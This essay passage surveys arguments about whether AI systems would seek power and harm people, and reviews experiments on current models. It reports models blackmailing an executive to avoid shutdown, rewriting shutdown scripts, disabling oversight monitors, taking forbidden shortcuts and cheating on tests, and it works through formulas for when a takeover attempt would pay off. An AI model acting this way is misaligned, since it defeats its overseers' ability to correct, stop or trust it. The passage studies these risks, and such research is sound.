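Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, tries to avoid random goals altogether. Take any one goal that a system needs time to achieve. If people might switch the system off or change its goal before it finishes, it can expect to achieve less. Let X be what it would achieve undisturbed, v the probability that people override it and L the loss it expects if they do. It can then expect to achieve

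X − vL

If X is 100, v is 5 percent and L is 40, this comes to 98. The figure falls as v rises, whatever the goal is. The argument applies to each goal separately, so Gallow's doubts about random desires don't affect it. Clark admits that the claim is almost true by definition once all its conditions are in place, so most of the dispute is about the conditions.

Achieving the goal must require the system to keep running with that goal unchanged. Many ambitious projects meet this condition, but not all do. A system that can delegate its task, or start a process that continues without it, may lose little by being switched off afterwards.

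The goal must also not depend on people's existence and welfare. A goal can be about people without depending on them in this way. For example, a world with no people would fully achieve the goal of minimizing human suffering.

The most doubtful condition is that the system doesn't expect overrides to correct its mistakes. Suppose it expects half of all overrides to leave it 40 worse off and the other half to prevent a mistake that would have left it 60 worse off. An override then leaves it 10 better off on average, so L is −10 and a higher chance of override improves its prospects. Clark accepts this. A system that is unsure of its goal or its own competence may have good reason to want human oversight.

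Thorstad makes a related point about a theorem by Elliott Thornley (2024). Thornley's agent can prevent people from pressing a shutdown button, leave the button alone or press it itself. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen if the button isn't pressed, and doesn't mind tampering with buttons as such, it will prevent the pressing. Thorstad replies that a request can change what an agent prefers. His dog would rather eat something it has found on a walk, but once he tells it to drop the thing, it would rather drop it. An urgent request also suggests that something terrible will happen if the agent carries on.

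This reply works for an agent that cares about people's wishes or thinks it might be mistaken, but not for a paperclip maximizer that is certain of its goal and its competence. Such a machine learns from the request only that people want to stop it. Thorstad answers that nobody has shown that AI systems will be so unconcerned, and that they may have several goals, including respect for human preferences. The formula X − vL can't show whether he is right, because it assumes the system has already dismissed the value of correction.

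Some designs avoid the argument by dropping another of its assumptions, that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents in small grid worlds to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. The agents learned to collect coins efficiently in runs of either length, without favoring the longer ones. Thorstad objects that this makes them less useful, because such an agent chooses at random between a short run and a long one even if the long one would yield far more coins.

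Even when all of Clark's conditions hold, the system may do best to accept human control. In the example, accepting control has an expected value of 98, and escaping it has a value of 100. If an attempt to escape had a 90 percent chance of success and failure left the system with nothing, the attempt would have an expected value of only 90. The system would need a better than 98 percent chance of success to make trying worthwhile. Even if it succeeded, it might lose the electricity, repairs and equipment that people supply. Clark therefore claims to have shown only that override lowers the value a system can expect, and leaves open what a system would do about it.

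### From power to harm

Seeking power doesn't necessarily take power away from people. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are so obliging that each would go along with whatever the others suggested, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power tends to disempower others.

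People could also lose power without losing their lives. Clark argues that an AI with the goal of promoting human welfare wouldn't kill everyone, but might make human control ineffective while people live well. Many people would still count that as a catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that an AI might want power, but not enough to destroy humanity for it. States seek power but don't obliterate every competitor, perhaps partly because they give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

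Instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting what a system will do when the system could gain nearly absolute power. But a system that is almost certain to gain that power also has the least need to kill people to get it. It could still harm people as a by-product, depending on what it did with its power.

If two futures differ only in whether people survive, a random goal is equally likely to favor either one, because every goal that ranks the future without people higher has a counterpart with the two values swapped. To predict harm, the cheapest-means view has to add that sparing people would use up the system's resources or time, or put the system at risk. Support for that claim comes from estimates like Christiano's and Greenblatt's, not from the theorems.

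Counting can produce a much grimmer answer if the system is free to choose among all possible arrangements of the matter around it, because very few of them contain living people. If people survive in only one of a thousand possible outcomes, and each outcome is equally likely to be the system's favorite, then 999 goals in a thousand are best served by a world without people. But Dreamland shows why such counts can mislead, since the answer depends on how one divides up the outcomes and whether they are equally likely. Training would have to make the outcome with people 999 times as likely to be the favorite as each of the others to make the odds even.

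## Which particular goals would lead to harm, and which would prevent it?

Developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing and then on examples of the behavior they want, which makes some goals far more likely than others. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that we can't predict what such a system will do from general incentives alone. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of a system smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. He thinks it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, so the risk depends on what might lead it to make that choice.

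### Incentives and motives

Amodei describes the argument for inevitable power-seeking as a claim about training. According to this argument, developers train a model on many kinds of task, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug. Gaining power helps with all of them, and the model generalizes from this. It may come to want power for its own sake, or it may get into the habit of reasoning about tasks in a way that leads it to seek power as a means. It then carries this tendency into the real world, which it treats as another task.

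Amodei objects that this mistakes a vague argument about incentives for a proof. It assumes that a model has one narrow goal and derives everything it does from that goal. He says Anthropic's research has found something much messier. While learning to predict human writing, a model picks up a vast range of humanlike motives and *personas*, or characters it can take on. Later training mostly selects among these personas rather than creating a goal from nothing. It can also teach the model how to go about a task, so the model doesn't have to derive its methods from the goal alone.

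Suppose a programming system notices that taking over the world would slightly raise its chance of finishing its program. If it always searches for whatever makes success most likely, it has a reason to consider doing so. If it has learned the habits of a good programmer, it might accept that the argument is sound and still go back to its code. People think in both ways. Reaching the Moon took more than habit, but experts rely heavily on trained judgment, and few of them would do something outrageous because of a clever argument.

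The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, calls Amodei's account of the pessimists a straw man. He argues that power is useful for any goal that doesn't directly conflict with having it, whether a system has one simple goal or a complicated set of them, and especially when the system's future goals are uncertain. He adds that a system that tries to be virtuous or follow moral rules could also conclude that it should become more powerful. Mowshowitz expects the psychological complexity of current models to fade as they lose their limitations, much as people come closer to acting optimally in a field they have mastered.

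Zvi also quotes Yudkowsky, who says it makes no difference how many goals a superintelligence has. Writers use a single goal because it is easier to explain. A system that values a paperclip at 2, a staple at 3 and a giant mechanical clock at 1,000 still places no value on people.

Yudkowsky's example shows that the argument doesn't require an AI with a single goal, but it works only because none of the goals he lists involves people. Amodei is hopeful because he thinks models get their motives from human writing, and most people want other people to live.

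Zvi's prediction is harder to assess because it concerns systems that don't exist yet. The comparison with human experts gives it only limited support. A chess champion who plays almost perfectly doesn't stop loving her children, so great skill at pursuing one goal doesn't have to remove the others. But developers might build less restrained systems because such systems get more done. In that case, one company's success in shaping its AI's motives wouldn't protect people from another company's AI.

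### Dangerous characters and false beliefs

Amodei thinks training is unpredictable, and that some of the strange behavior it produces will be coherent, persistent and destructive. For example, a model trained on many stories about AIs rebelling against people may come to expect that it will rebel too. Another may decide that humanity deserves to die for eating animals, or conclude that it is in a video game it can win only by defeating all the other players. Another may develop a personality that people would call psychotic, paranoid or violent in a human.

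An AI could even seek power because of its character, rather than because it calculates that power would serve some other goal. Amodei points out that some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything an evil mastermind might achieve, and a model could pick up the same taste from fiction. Giving such a model a different final goal would remove the harm, so the harm counts as goal-driven under the swap test.

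A system could care a great deal about people and still kill them if it believed they were characters in a video game. Correcting that belief would be enough to prevent the harm, without changing the system's final goals. Protective goals therefore prevent harm only if the system recognizes people as people.

Amodei gives no estimate of how likely each of these possibilities is. He compares them to failures in human upbringing. Most people learn not to hurt others, but a small fraction do severe harm because of their brains, experiences or surroundings. A similar fraction could be more dangerous among AI systems, because developers can run millions of copies of one model. If one copy in a million went wrong, ten million copies would include ten dangerous ones. Many systems might also fail at the same time, because companies use similar training methods, and then people couldn't count on other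 systems to stop the dangerous ones. Anthropic has already seen small-scale versions of some of these problems in experiments.

### Good values carried too far

An AI could also do terrible harm by extending values that most people admire. People often justify treating humans better than animals by pointing to our intelligence, our art or the richness of our experience. A superintelligence that learned this reasoning could apply it to minds as far above ours as ours are above an animal's. It might then see no reason to leave the Earth to people when it could use the same matter for wiser and happier beings.

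If an AI valued one being of some other kind as much as a thousand people, it would value eight million of them as much as all of humanity. If the resources that keep people alive could support nine million of these beings, replacing everyone would look like an improvement to the AI.

The system could harm people without disliking them, just as hardly anyone planning a hydroelectric dam counts what the squirrels in the valley will lose. The system might not even wait for people to get out of the way, because any delay would postpone the better world it aims to create.

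One possible fix is to count all minds above some threshold equally. Wiser beings then couldn't outrank people, but a system that adds up lives might still take people's resources to fill the universe with as many minds as possible just above the threshold. It would also have to decide whether two minds lose half their combined value when they merge into one.

Developers might find this flaw hard to detect, because the system could give sensible answers about whether to save a child or a puppy, or how much to spend on a hospital. Its values would diverge from ours only once it could create new kinds of minds.

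Making the system kinder wouldn't fix the problem, since concern for other minds drives the replacement. The system would need some limit on what it may do for those minds, such as a refusal to kill people who are already alive, even if doing so would increase total wellbeing. Another option is to make the system partial to humanity, committed to its survival as a government is to its own citizens. This would protect people better, but the system would lack the wide concern for others that many people would want an AI to have.

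### Grudges, spite and haste

Amodei's examples mostly involve a system that draws a strange conclusion. Greenblatt, in his post for Redwood Research, considers preferences about people that training might instil directly. People are prominent in almost everything a model learns from, so it could develop preferences about them that its developers never intended. It might want them dead, or want to rewire their brains so that they strongly approve of it. Greenblatt counts such rewiring as death if it turns someone into a very different person without their informed consent.

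He guesses that, after a takeover, active motives of this sort contribute about an 8 percent chance of many deaths and a 4 percent chance of extinction. His estimates aren't higher partly because a system that reflected on its preferences would probably end up caring about something less specific than the people who happen to be alive. But if reflection could remove a system's grudge against living people, it might also remove its fondness for them.

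*Spite* means valuing harm to others for its own sake. A model could learn it from human writing, which is full of revenge. Greenblatt also mentions threats, where an AI harms people, or accepts payment to harm them, to pressure someone who cares about them. He thinks the results would probably be worse than death. A spiteful system might give up resources to hurt people.

A high discount rate can make even a short delay unacceptable to an AI, and that rate need not have anything to do with people. Greenblatt notes that several kinds of preference could have the same effect without being ordinary impatience. For example, a system that wants to be the first to achieve something may lose everything by waiting a month, even if it values the distant future as much as the present.

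### Why slight care might be likely

In an exchange with Soares, Christiano argues that AI systems could quite easily end up with a slight degree of what he calls kindness, a willingness to use some resources to help whatever weak creatures happen to exist get what they want. He doesn't claim that an AI would make large sacrifices, and he doesn't address the possibility that it would be spiteful.

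His main evidence is that humanity, he thinks, would collectively give much more than a millionth of its resources to protecting the preferences of weaker creatures. He reads Soares and Yudkowsky as giving a 90 percent chance that an AI would devote less than a trillionth to this, which would mean they are confident that AI systems will be at least a million times less kind than humanity, the only example of a smart mind we have.

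Christiano also argues that slight care becomes more likely the messier a system's preferences are. Suppose a system has a million motives of equal strength, and each has a one in a million chance of being concern for existing people. The chance that at least one of them is comes to

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

or 63 percent. That motive would have a millionth of the system's total concern, which is far more than the one part in 60 billion that a month's delay costs. The calculation assumes that the motives form independently. If they all grew out of one source, such as a score that the system learned to maximize, they might all leave people out.

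Competition would do little to eliminate kindness that takes so few resources. If kindness reduced the size of a line of AI systems by a billionth in each generation, the line would be only about a millionth smaller than an indifferent rival after a thousand generations. Competition would have a larger effect in a close race, where a delay of a few days can lose a system a large share of the total.

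Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to circumstances such as the need to trade favors, life among relatives and the use of empathy to understand other people. He concludes that other minds are unlikely to develop it. Christiano draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that if many separate things push creatures toward kindness, other minds will probably have their own reasons to develop it. Language models learn by imitating people, who are often kind, and developers reward them for being helpful. He accepts that this might make an AI only 50 percent likely, or somewhat less, to care even slightly about people, but he thinks a figure near zero is absurd.

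In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a difference between training and evolution. Evolution could not make people aim at spreading their genes, because until recently nobody knew what genes were. Language models learn early on what helpfulness and honesty are, so later training can use those concepts to shape their goals. Carlsmith grants that a model can understand these concepts without being motivated by them.

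A messy set of preferences could also contain a faint wish to maximize law-abiding behavior, or to create endless rewarding work for a personal assistant. If a faint wish is enough to save people, one of these might be enough to ruin their lives. Greenblatt replies that an AI could use few resources to keep people alive while doing something else with the Earth. This only addresses AIs that want the planet, not ones that want to do something to people.

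The objection Christiano finds most convincing is that evolution shaped people when they were not yet smart enough to work out when kindness didn't benefit them, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. He thinks further training would remove kindness only if kindness were a disadvantage in the training tasks. It could be, because companies may well train AI systems to win in business or war.

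### Would it survive reflection?

Soares claims that making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as aligning it completely. He thinks the hard part is getting it to care about the right beings in the right way, and to keep doing so after it starts to revise itself. If developers could do that at a strength of one in a billion, they could probably make it care more.

His essay *Niceness is unnatural* gives several reasons to expect that trying to train an AI to be kind would fail. Our ancestors could have gained the benefits of kindness in many other ways, and human empathy depends on quirks of the human brain. An AI's goals may also start out as a jumble of things that correlated with success in training. Once the AI notices conflicts among these goals, the result depends heavily on how it resolves them, and kindness probably gets "shredded under reflection".

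In their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that an AI would acquire preferences just because its training texts mention them. If it did, they say, it would care roughly as much about Hell as about Heaven, unless something made it favor the things people speak of fondly. To show how much one missing value can matter, they say that a superintelligence with every human value except a liking for novelty might repeat the same "best" day forever.

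In his reply to Christiano, Soares questions whether people are kind in the required sense. He might pay five dollars to give all the fish in the world what they want, but not if the same money could help them develop into creatures that understood friendship. His other values would lead him to choose a future the fish had never asked for.

Christiano answers that when a creature dislikes the help it is getting, most people try something else or ask what it wants, and they can always leave it alone. He doesn't think an AI needs a deep theory of human preferences to notice that people don't want to die. Soares says the exchange made him think it somewhat more likely that a misaligned AI would keep people and warp them instead of killing them, and he puts the chance of that at one in a thousand or more.

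Under Bostrom's convergence thesis, a system that cares even slightly about people has a reason to keep caring about them, because keeping its final goals unchanged is one of the five instrumental goals. Soares's argument applies earlier, while the system is still settling its final goals. How long this period lasts, and whether people can correct the system during it, may therefore matter more than how much the system cares about people at the start.

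### People, or something like people

Oliver Habryka, who joined the exchange, expects that an AI with any concern for humanlike creatures would end up caring about an ideal version of them. He speculates that a language model's ideal might be minds much better than ours at producing internet text. A reader of Greenblatt's post thinks that if an AI still had some concern for people after a takeover, the most likely result would be crude simulated humans who constantly say "amazing work!!!"

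Whether actual people survive depends on whether the AI cares about a type of thing or about individuals. Someone who loves their country's culture might rewrite much of it if they could, and consider it improved, but most people wouldn't take their friends apart and reassemble them to suit their own tastes. Christiano has concern for individuals in mind. He distinguishes between liking the look of cows, which better cow-shaped objects might satisfy, and wanting actual cows to get what they want.

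Habryka doubts that the second kind would last. He compares "respecting the preferences of existing weak agents" to the respect people once had for the gods in the sky. Their descendants lost that respect because they stopped believing the gods existed, not because they decided to be cruel to them. A superintelligence might likewise come to see "existing", "weak" and "preferences" as confused ideas.

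Greenblatt finds this implausible as a prediction about people. He thinks most humans, however long they thought about it, would still want to keep alive anyone who objected to dying. The comparison with gods also seems weak, because people stopped respecting the gods when they found no evidence that the gods existed. A superintelligence would find plenty of evidence that people exist and that they object to being replaced. It could still decide that their objections don't matter, but that would be a change in its values rather than a discovery about the world.

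### Systems with many values

Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that a capable agent has to hold many values and can't maximize a single one. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of roughly 60 turns, which gives

30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

possible games, far too many for any computer to examine. In the real world there are even more possibilities. An intelligent agent therefore needs something to tell it which few are worth considering, and in living things a large collection of partly conflicting values does this. Language models learn what is relevant from human writing, and absorb human values along with it. Heylighen concludes that a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest human flesh as a raw material.

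He makes a similar point about removing obstacles. A paperclip maximizer would have to deal with an endless series of them, such as hurricanes, rust, termites and nesting birds, and each remedy could create new problems, as when using metal to avoid termites leads to rust.

The chess example counts against his conclusion. Chess programs beat the best human players while examining a tiny fraction of the possible games, and their only goal is to win. They need a good way of judging positions, but that judgment doesn't have to include any other goal. A system also doesn't have to list every obstacle before it seeks power. Money is useful partly because its owner can use it to deal with problems that nobody foresaw, so pursuing instrumental goals such as acquiring resources is one way to cope with having too many possibilities to examine.

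Heylighen is more convincing about current language models. Competing values often restrain one another, since a plan that is extreme by one standard tends to be bad by another. He thinks harmful plans are implausible continuations of the human writing that models are trained on, whereas Amodei worries that the same writing makes rebellion a very plausible continuation of a story about AI. Which continuation is more plausible to a model depends on the situation it infers from its input. Yudkowsky and Soares warn in *If Anyone Builds It* that an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time isn't necessarily 95 percent nice.

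Heylighen also accepts that a helpful system might do something unethical to achieve its user's goal. If a user is about to lose their job, it might find damaging information about the boss and use it for blackmail. He expects training to prevent such obvious wrongs. In this example, though, a system with no wish to survive and no single overriding goal would still harm one person because doing so was an effective way to help another. That is close to a small-scale version of what the cheapest-means view predicts.

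### What follows for training

If particular goals decide the outcome, shaping an AI's character is one of the most important things its developers do. Anthropic trains Claude with a written constitution that explains values and the reasons for them instead of listing many rules. Amodei hopes this will give Claude a clear picture of a good AI to imitate, much as a child might imitate a hero in a book. He says training an AI's character generalizes surprisingly well to new situations. But he says nobody can be sure this will continue, so he also wants researchers to look inside models for signs of problems.

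Yudkowsky and Soares think character training would have to produce the right kind of care and make it last, and that getting this slightly wrong could still be fatal. They think an AI that reliably did what people meant would be enough in principle, so developers wouldn't have to write down every human value. They call the current methods for building such an AI "alchemy", and expect a race between companies to make failure more likely.

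Carlsmith agrees that slightly wrong long-term goals could lead to a worthless future if a superintelligence pursued them hard enough. He therefore wants developers to avoid giving AIs such goals where possible, and to train AIs to refuse certain actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. He thinks this leaves more room for error. An image classifier can be reliable enough to use even if it makes mistakes no human would make. Similarly, an AI with strange motives might be safe if it refused dangerous actions in the situations it actually met.

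He breaks an AI's motives into four parts: how satisfied it is with its best permitted option (S), how averse it is to the forbidden actions themselves (I), how much it fears failure (F) and how much it wants the power it could gain (G). A simple way to combine them is to say that an AI with a probability p of success attempts a takeover if

pG − (1 − p)F − I > S

Suppose G is 100, F is 50 and S is 60. With a 60 percent chance of success, the left-hand side is 40 minus I. That is below 60 even if the AI has no aversion to takeover, so it doesn't try. With a 90 percent chance, its aversion has to be at least 25 to hold it back, and if success is certain, at least 40. As an AI becomes more powerful, the risk of failure deters it less, so its restraint depends more on its character.

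Developers can also raise S by giving the AI whatever it wants that takes few resources to provide, as Redwood Research proposes. This helps much less if the AI's goal is open-ended, because it could get far more by taking over than from any permitted option.

Carlsmith doesn't think refusals are enough in the long run. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs to turn down power if their motives are alien, and hopes that earlier systems can help people find something better. A system that still has long-term goals may look for the nearest plan that its training didn't rule out. If it has learned only that it must not kill people, it won't release a pandemic to make a takeover easier, but it may still let its factories make the Earth unlivable, because nobody taught it to treat the resulting deaths as killing.

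## What do experiments on current models show about means and goals?

Suppose an AI model blackmails an engineer who is about to switch it off. It may do this because it can't finish its task once it is off and has no honest way to stay on. Or it may have picked up the character of a ruthless machine from fiction, in which case it might have blackmailed the engineer even if it had an honest way to stay on. The transcript could look much the same in both cases.

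### How to tell the explanations apart

To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to vary the model's goal and the difficulty of solving the task honestly, one at a time. For example, an agent might have to finish an analysis before its server closes. It can ask for an extension or tamper with the controls to keep the server running. In three versions of the experiment, the agent gets the extension at once, gets it after a day, or can't get it. The figures in this table are invented to show the pattern each explanation predicts.

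| Why the model tampers | Extension at once | Extension after a day | No extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| To finish the analysis | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| Because it likes defying people | 40% | 40% | 40% |

A model that valued staying on for its own sake would be harder to spot, because an extension also keeps it on for a while. It would reveal this goal by tampering after it had finished the analysis.

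The researchers would then repeat the experiment with other goals, in effect running the swap test and the levelled case in a laboratory. If the agent tampers about as often to finish a sales report as to finish cancer research, that favors the cheapest-means view. If a model with different training faces the same choice and never tampers, that favors the particular-goals view. Both results could easily occur together.

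Experiments that change a model's assigned task don't change its final goals. A model that works hard on a sales report may care about following instructions, scoring well or behaving like a good employee, and it would still care about the same things if it were assigned cancer research instead. To test the effect of different final goals, researchers have to train the model differently or compare it with models from other developers.

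### Raising the price of honesty

The closest thing to this experiment is *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), which gave ten models seven office-style computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut around it. In one task, a cloud service is running out of money. The agent can scale the service down and ask for a bigger budget, or it can take another team's credits without approval. Each task had eight versions, and each model did each version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The prompts didn't point out the shortcut.

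The models took a shortcut in 5.1 percent of runs. The rate depended heavily on the version, as these six show, with 210 runs of each:

| Version | Runs with a shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 1.9% |
| The same, but success is critical | 1.9% |
| Policy on the shortcut is vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |
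| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 17.6% |

Blocking the official route made shortcuts about nine times as common, while telling the models that success was critical made no difference. The models also almost never took a permitted shortcut that didn't help with the task. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues read the transcripts and confirmed that 83 shortcuts were attempts to complete the task. In 74 of these, the model had tried the official route first. These results fit the first row of the imaginary table.

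But even with the official route blocked, the models took no shortcut in more than four runs out of five, and they differed greatly from one another. Two Gemini models took shortcuts in about 17 percent of their runs. The other eight together did so in 2.2 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. When GLM-5.1 found itself 500 credits short, it took them from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and left the task unfinished. Both faced the same price, so the difference probably comes from how their developers trained them. (Some models may also have abstained because they didn't find the shortcut.)

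In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, they took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. When they also had an approved way to report the problem, they took the shortcut in only 4 of 18. A reminder of the policy worked equally well. So making compliance easier or restating the rule can steer these models, at least when the stakes are a few hundred cloud credits.

### Blackmail

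The best-known experiment of this kind is Anthropic's agentic misalignment study from June 2025. The researchers put 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers in charge of email at a fictional company (design described in Chin 2026, *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*). Each model had an ordinary business task and learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down later that day. The researchers had deliberately closed off less harmful ways to reach its goal. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive called off the shutdown, and most of the 16 turned to blackmail, corporate spying or something similar in at least some runs. Instructing the models not to blackmail anyone or leak information reduced the behavior but did not end it.

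So far, this is what the cheapest-means view would predict. But in another version of the experiment, the researchers gave the model no particular goal and told it that its replacement would share its goals and do the job better. A model that cared only about the company's success should have welcomed the replacement, yet most models still resorted to blackmail. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others doubted that the new model had the same goals, in which case the blackmail would again be a means of protecting their own. The researchers suspected a mixture of causes.

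Anthropic has since investigated the cause in its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations: safety training had accidentally rewarded the behavior, the behavior had spread from training on other tasks, or safety training had left gaps. They now think the gaps are largely responsible. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, with hardly any cases where the model acts on its own. They suggest that the model treated the prompt about the fictional company as the opening of a dramatic story and drew on what it had read about how AIs behave in such stories.

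Researchers tested whether a model's character affects its behavior by changing the character while leaving the situation the same. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, a model misbehaved less after being trained on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably, though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Training on a larger set of such stories, together with documents about Claude's constitution, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Blackmail was just as useful in the test as before, so the improvement must have come from the model's dispositions. This is good evidence for the view that harm depends on an AI's particular goals, and it fits Amodei's account of personas.

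Kutasov and colleagues also tried training the model on thousands of examples in which an AI turns down a similar temptation. Averaged over three tests, misbehavior fell only from 22 to 15 percent. It fell to about 3 percent when the examples included the AI's reasons. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, worked equally well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on situations resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. This is a mild form of Carlsmith's worry that a system will look for the nearest plan its training didn't rule out.

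### Sabotaging the off switch

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, ran a simpler test in 2025. A model had to solve a series of math problems. Partway through, it was told that asking for the next problem would set off a script that shut down its machine. According to Chin, OpenAI's o3 rewrote or disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, it still rewrote or disabled the script in 7 of 100.

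Researchers at Google DeepMind thought that the models were confused about which instruction took priority, since the user had also asked them to finish the math. They rewrote the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown had priority over everything else, and resistance disappeared in the three models they tested. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a one-week replication with a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini. The model resisted shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's original prompt and in none of 100 with the clearer one.

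The Google DeepMind team also tested whether models would resist a shutdown that didn't interfere with their task, by moving it to after the model had submitted its answers. Every model complied every time. With the clearer prompt, the models complied even when they learned that the developers would wipe them and install a newer model. These results are hard to reconcile with a strong final goal of survival.

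A model that disables a shutdown script to finish its math fits the cheapest-means view fairly well, since it is a small-scale version of Omohundro's chess robot. The main disagreement is over how reassuring it is if a one-sentence instruction can make the model put shutdown above the task. If it can, developers may be able to impose other limits just as easily. Skeptics reply that such an instruction covers only shutdown, and that a capable system will find many other useful actions that nobody thought to forbid.

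Rewording the prompt also doesn't stop every model from resisting shutdown. Palisade repeated its test in October 2025 with stronger wording, and Chin reports that xAI's Grok 4 still interfered with the shutdown about 90 percent of the time. Models also resisted more when Palisade told them that they would never run again. The Google DeepMind researchers found that Palisade's wording worked less well than their own, so the prompts may explain part of the difference.

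In an earlier test, Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o1 a goal, either with or without forceful instructions to pursue it. The model tried to disable the system monitoring it in about 5 percent of runs with those instructions and less than 1 percent without them. How often a model tries to escape oversight therefore seems to depend partly on how much weight it gives the assigned task.

### Cheating on tests

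*Reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing the job the score is supposed to measure. Developers train coding models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward, and the reward often depends on passing automated tests. A model can pass them by writing good software or by finding out what the tests check for, and it can learn the second method without having a goal of harming anyone.

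In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 difficult programming tasks from large open-source projects, three times each. He had removed every trace of the official solutions and cut off internet access. Eight of the models searched for the solutions anyway, typically after an honest attempt had stalled. They did this rarely or never on the easiest tasks. The ninth model, Claude Opus 4.8, searched outside its task only once, and that search was probably part of the task. Gui thinks the other models learned the habit in training environments where answers were available.

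A comparison of two related models shows the role of training more directly. DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6 percent of cases, while R1-Zero, a version that had gone through further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 percent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes this comparison using figures from the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), where R1-Zero had the highest rate of any model and two Claude 4.5 models had a rate of zero.

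*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured cheating by how much worse a program does on hidden tests than on tests visible to the agent that wrote it. Its 30 tasks range from a small file reader to a whole operating system kernel. Every leading agent did almost perfectly on the visible tests and worse on the hidden ones, and smaller models had larger gaps. One agent was supposed to write a compiler, which translates code for a machine to run, but it produced 2,900 lines that just listed the right outputs for the test inputs.

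AI models now cheat on tests often enough to make measurements of their ability unreliable. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates how many hours of human work a software task can require before a model's success rate falls to 50%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software setup.

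The UK's AI Security Institute examined whether more capable models cheat more often in its tests of hacking skills, which set rules about what a model may attack. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model broke the rules some of the time. More capable models didn't do so more often, although they might be expected to find more ways to cheat. One model's persistence set off a security alert at the institute but did no damage. The models included recent versions of Claude, so a score of zero on one benchmark doesn't guarantee honesty on another.

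The models mostly don't seem to regard their cheating as wrong. When AISI asked them about it afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a study in which 72 percent of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, which often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. AISI found that models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning. Neither pattern looks like malice, though that would matter little to someone harmed by a model's expedient choice.

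According to the argument that Amodei describes, training on many tasks will teach models to seek power. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested a similar claim in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*. They gave the same 76 prompts, on topics such as evading shutdown, copying itself and hiding unwanted behavior, to 16 snapshots of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, taken at successive stages of its training. Before reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, 25 percent of the model's responses expressed this kind of reasoning, or 38 percent when measured after an intermediate stage of training. The share peaked at 46 percent early in the reinforcement learning and fell to 12 percent by the end.

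This is evidence against a simple version of the prediction, in which more training on tasks always means more power-seeking. The evidence is not very strong, partly because the two AI judges that scored the responses agreed only 69 percent of the time, and only 55 percent at the peak. The test also measured what the model wrote, whereas R1-Zero actually used loopholes. A model could learn to stop talking about power while getting better at taking shortcuts.

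### Narrow lessons, broad hostility

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write code with security flaws without mentioning them. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) puts the rate of harmful answers at 20 percent on eight selected questions and 6 percent on a list of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance.

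As a control, the researchers trained a model on nearly identical flawed code but presented it as material for a course on computer security. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the model must have learned something from the apparent intention behind the code. One explanation is that the model treats the flawed code as a clue to what sort of author it is supposed to be, and an author who secretly sabotages a customer's program probably behaves badly in other ways. A rival explanation is that the misalignment is broad because training also alters parts of the network that govern unrelated behavior.

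Several studies support the first account, at least in part. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) examined four open models and found that this kind of training strengthens patterns of activity linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Strengthening a single pattern in a normal model made up to 62 percent of its answers misaligned, and weakening one in a misaligned model returned it almost to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text that activates these patterns and found many stories about villains and domination.

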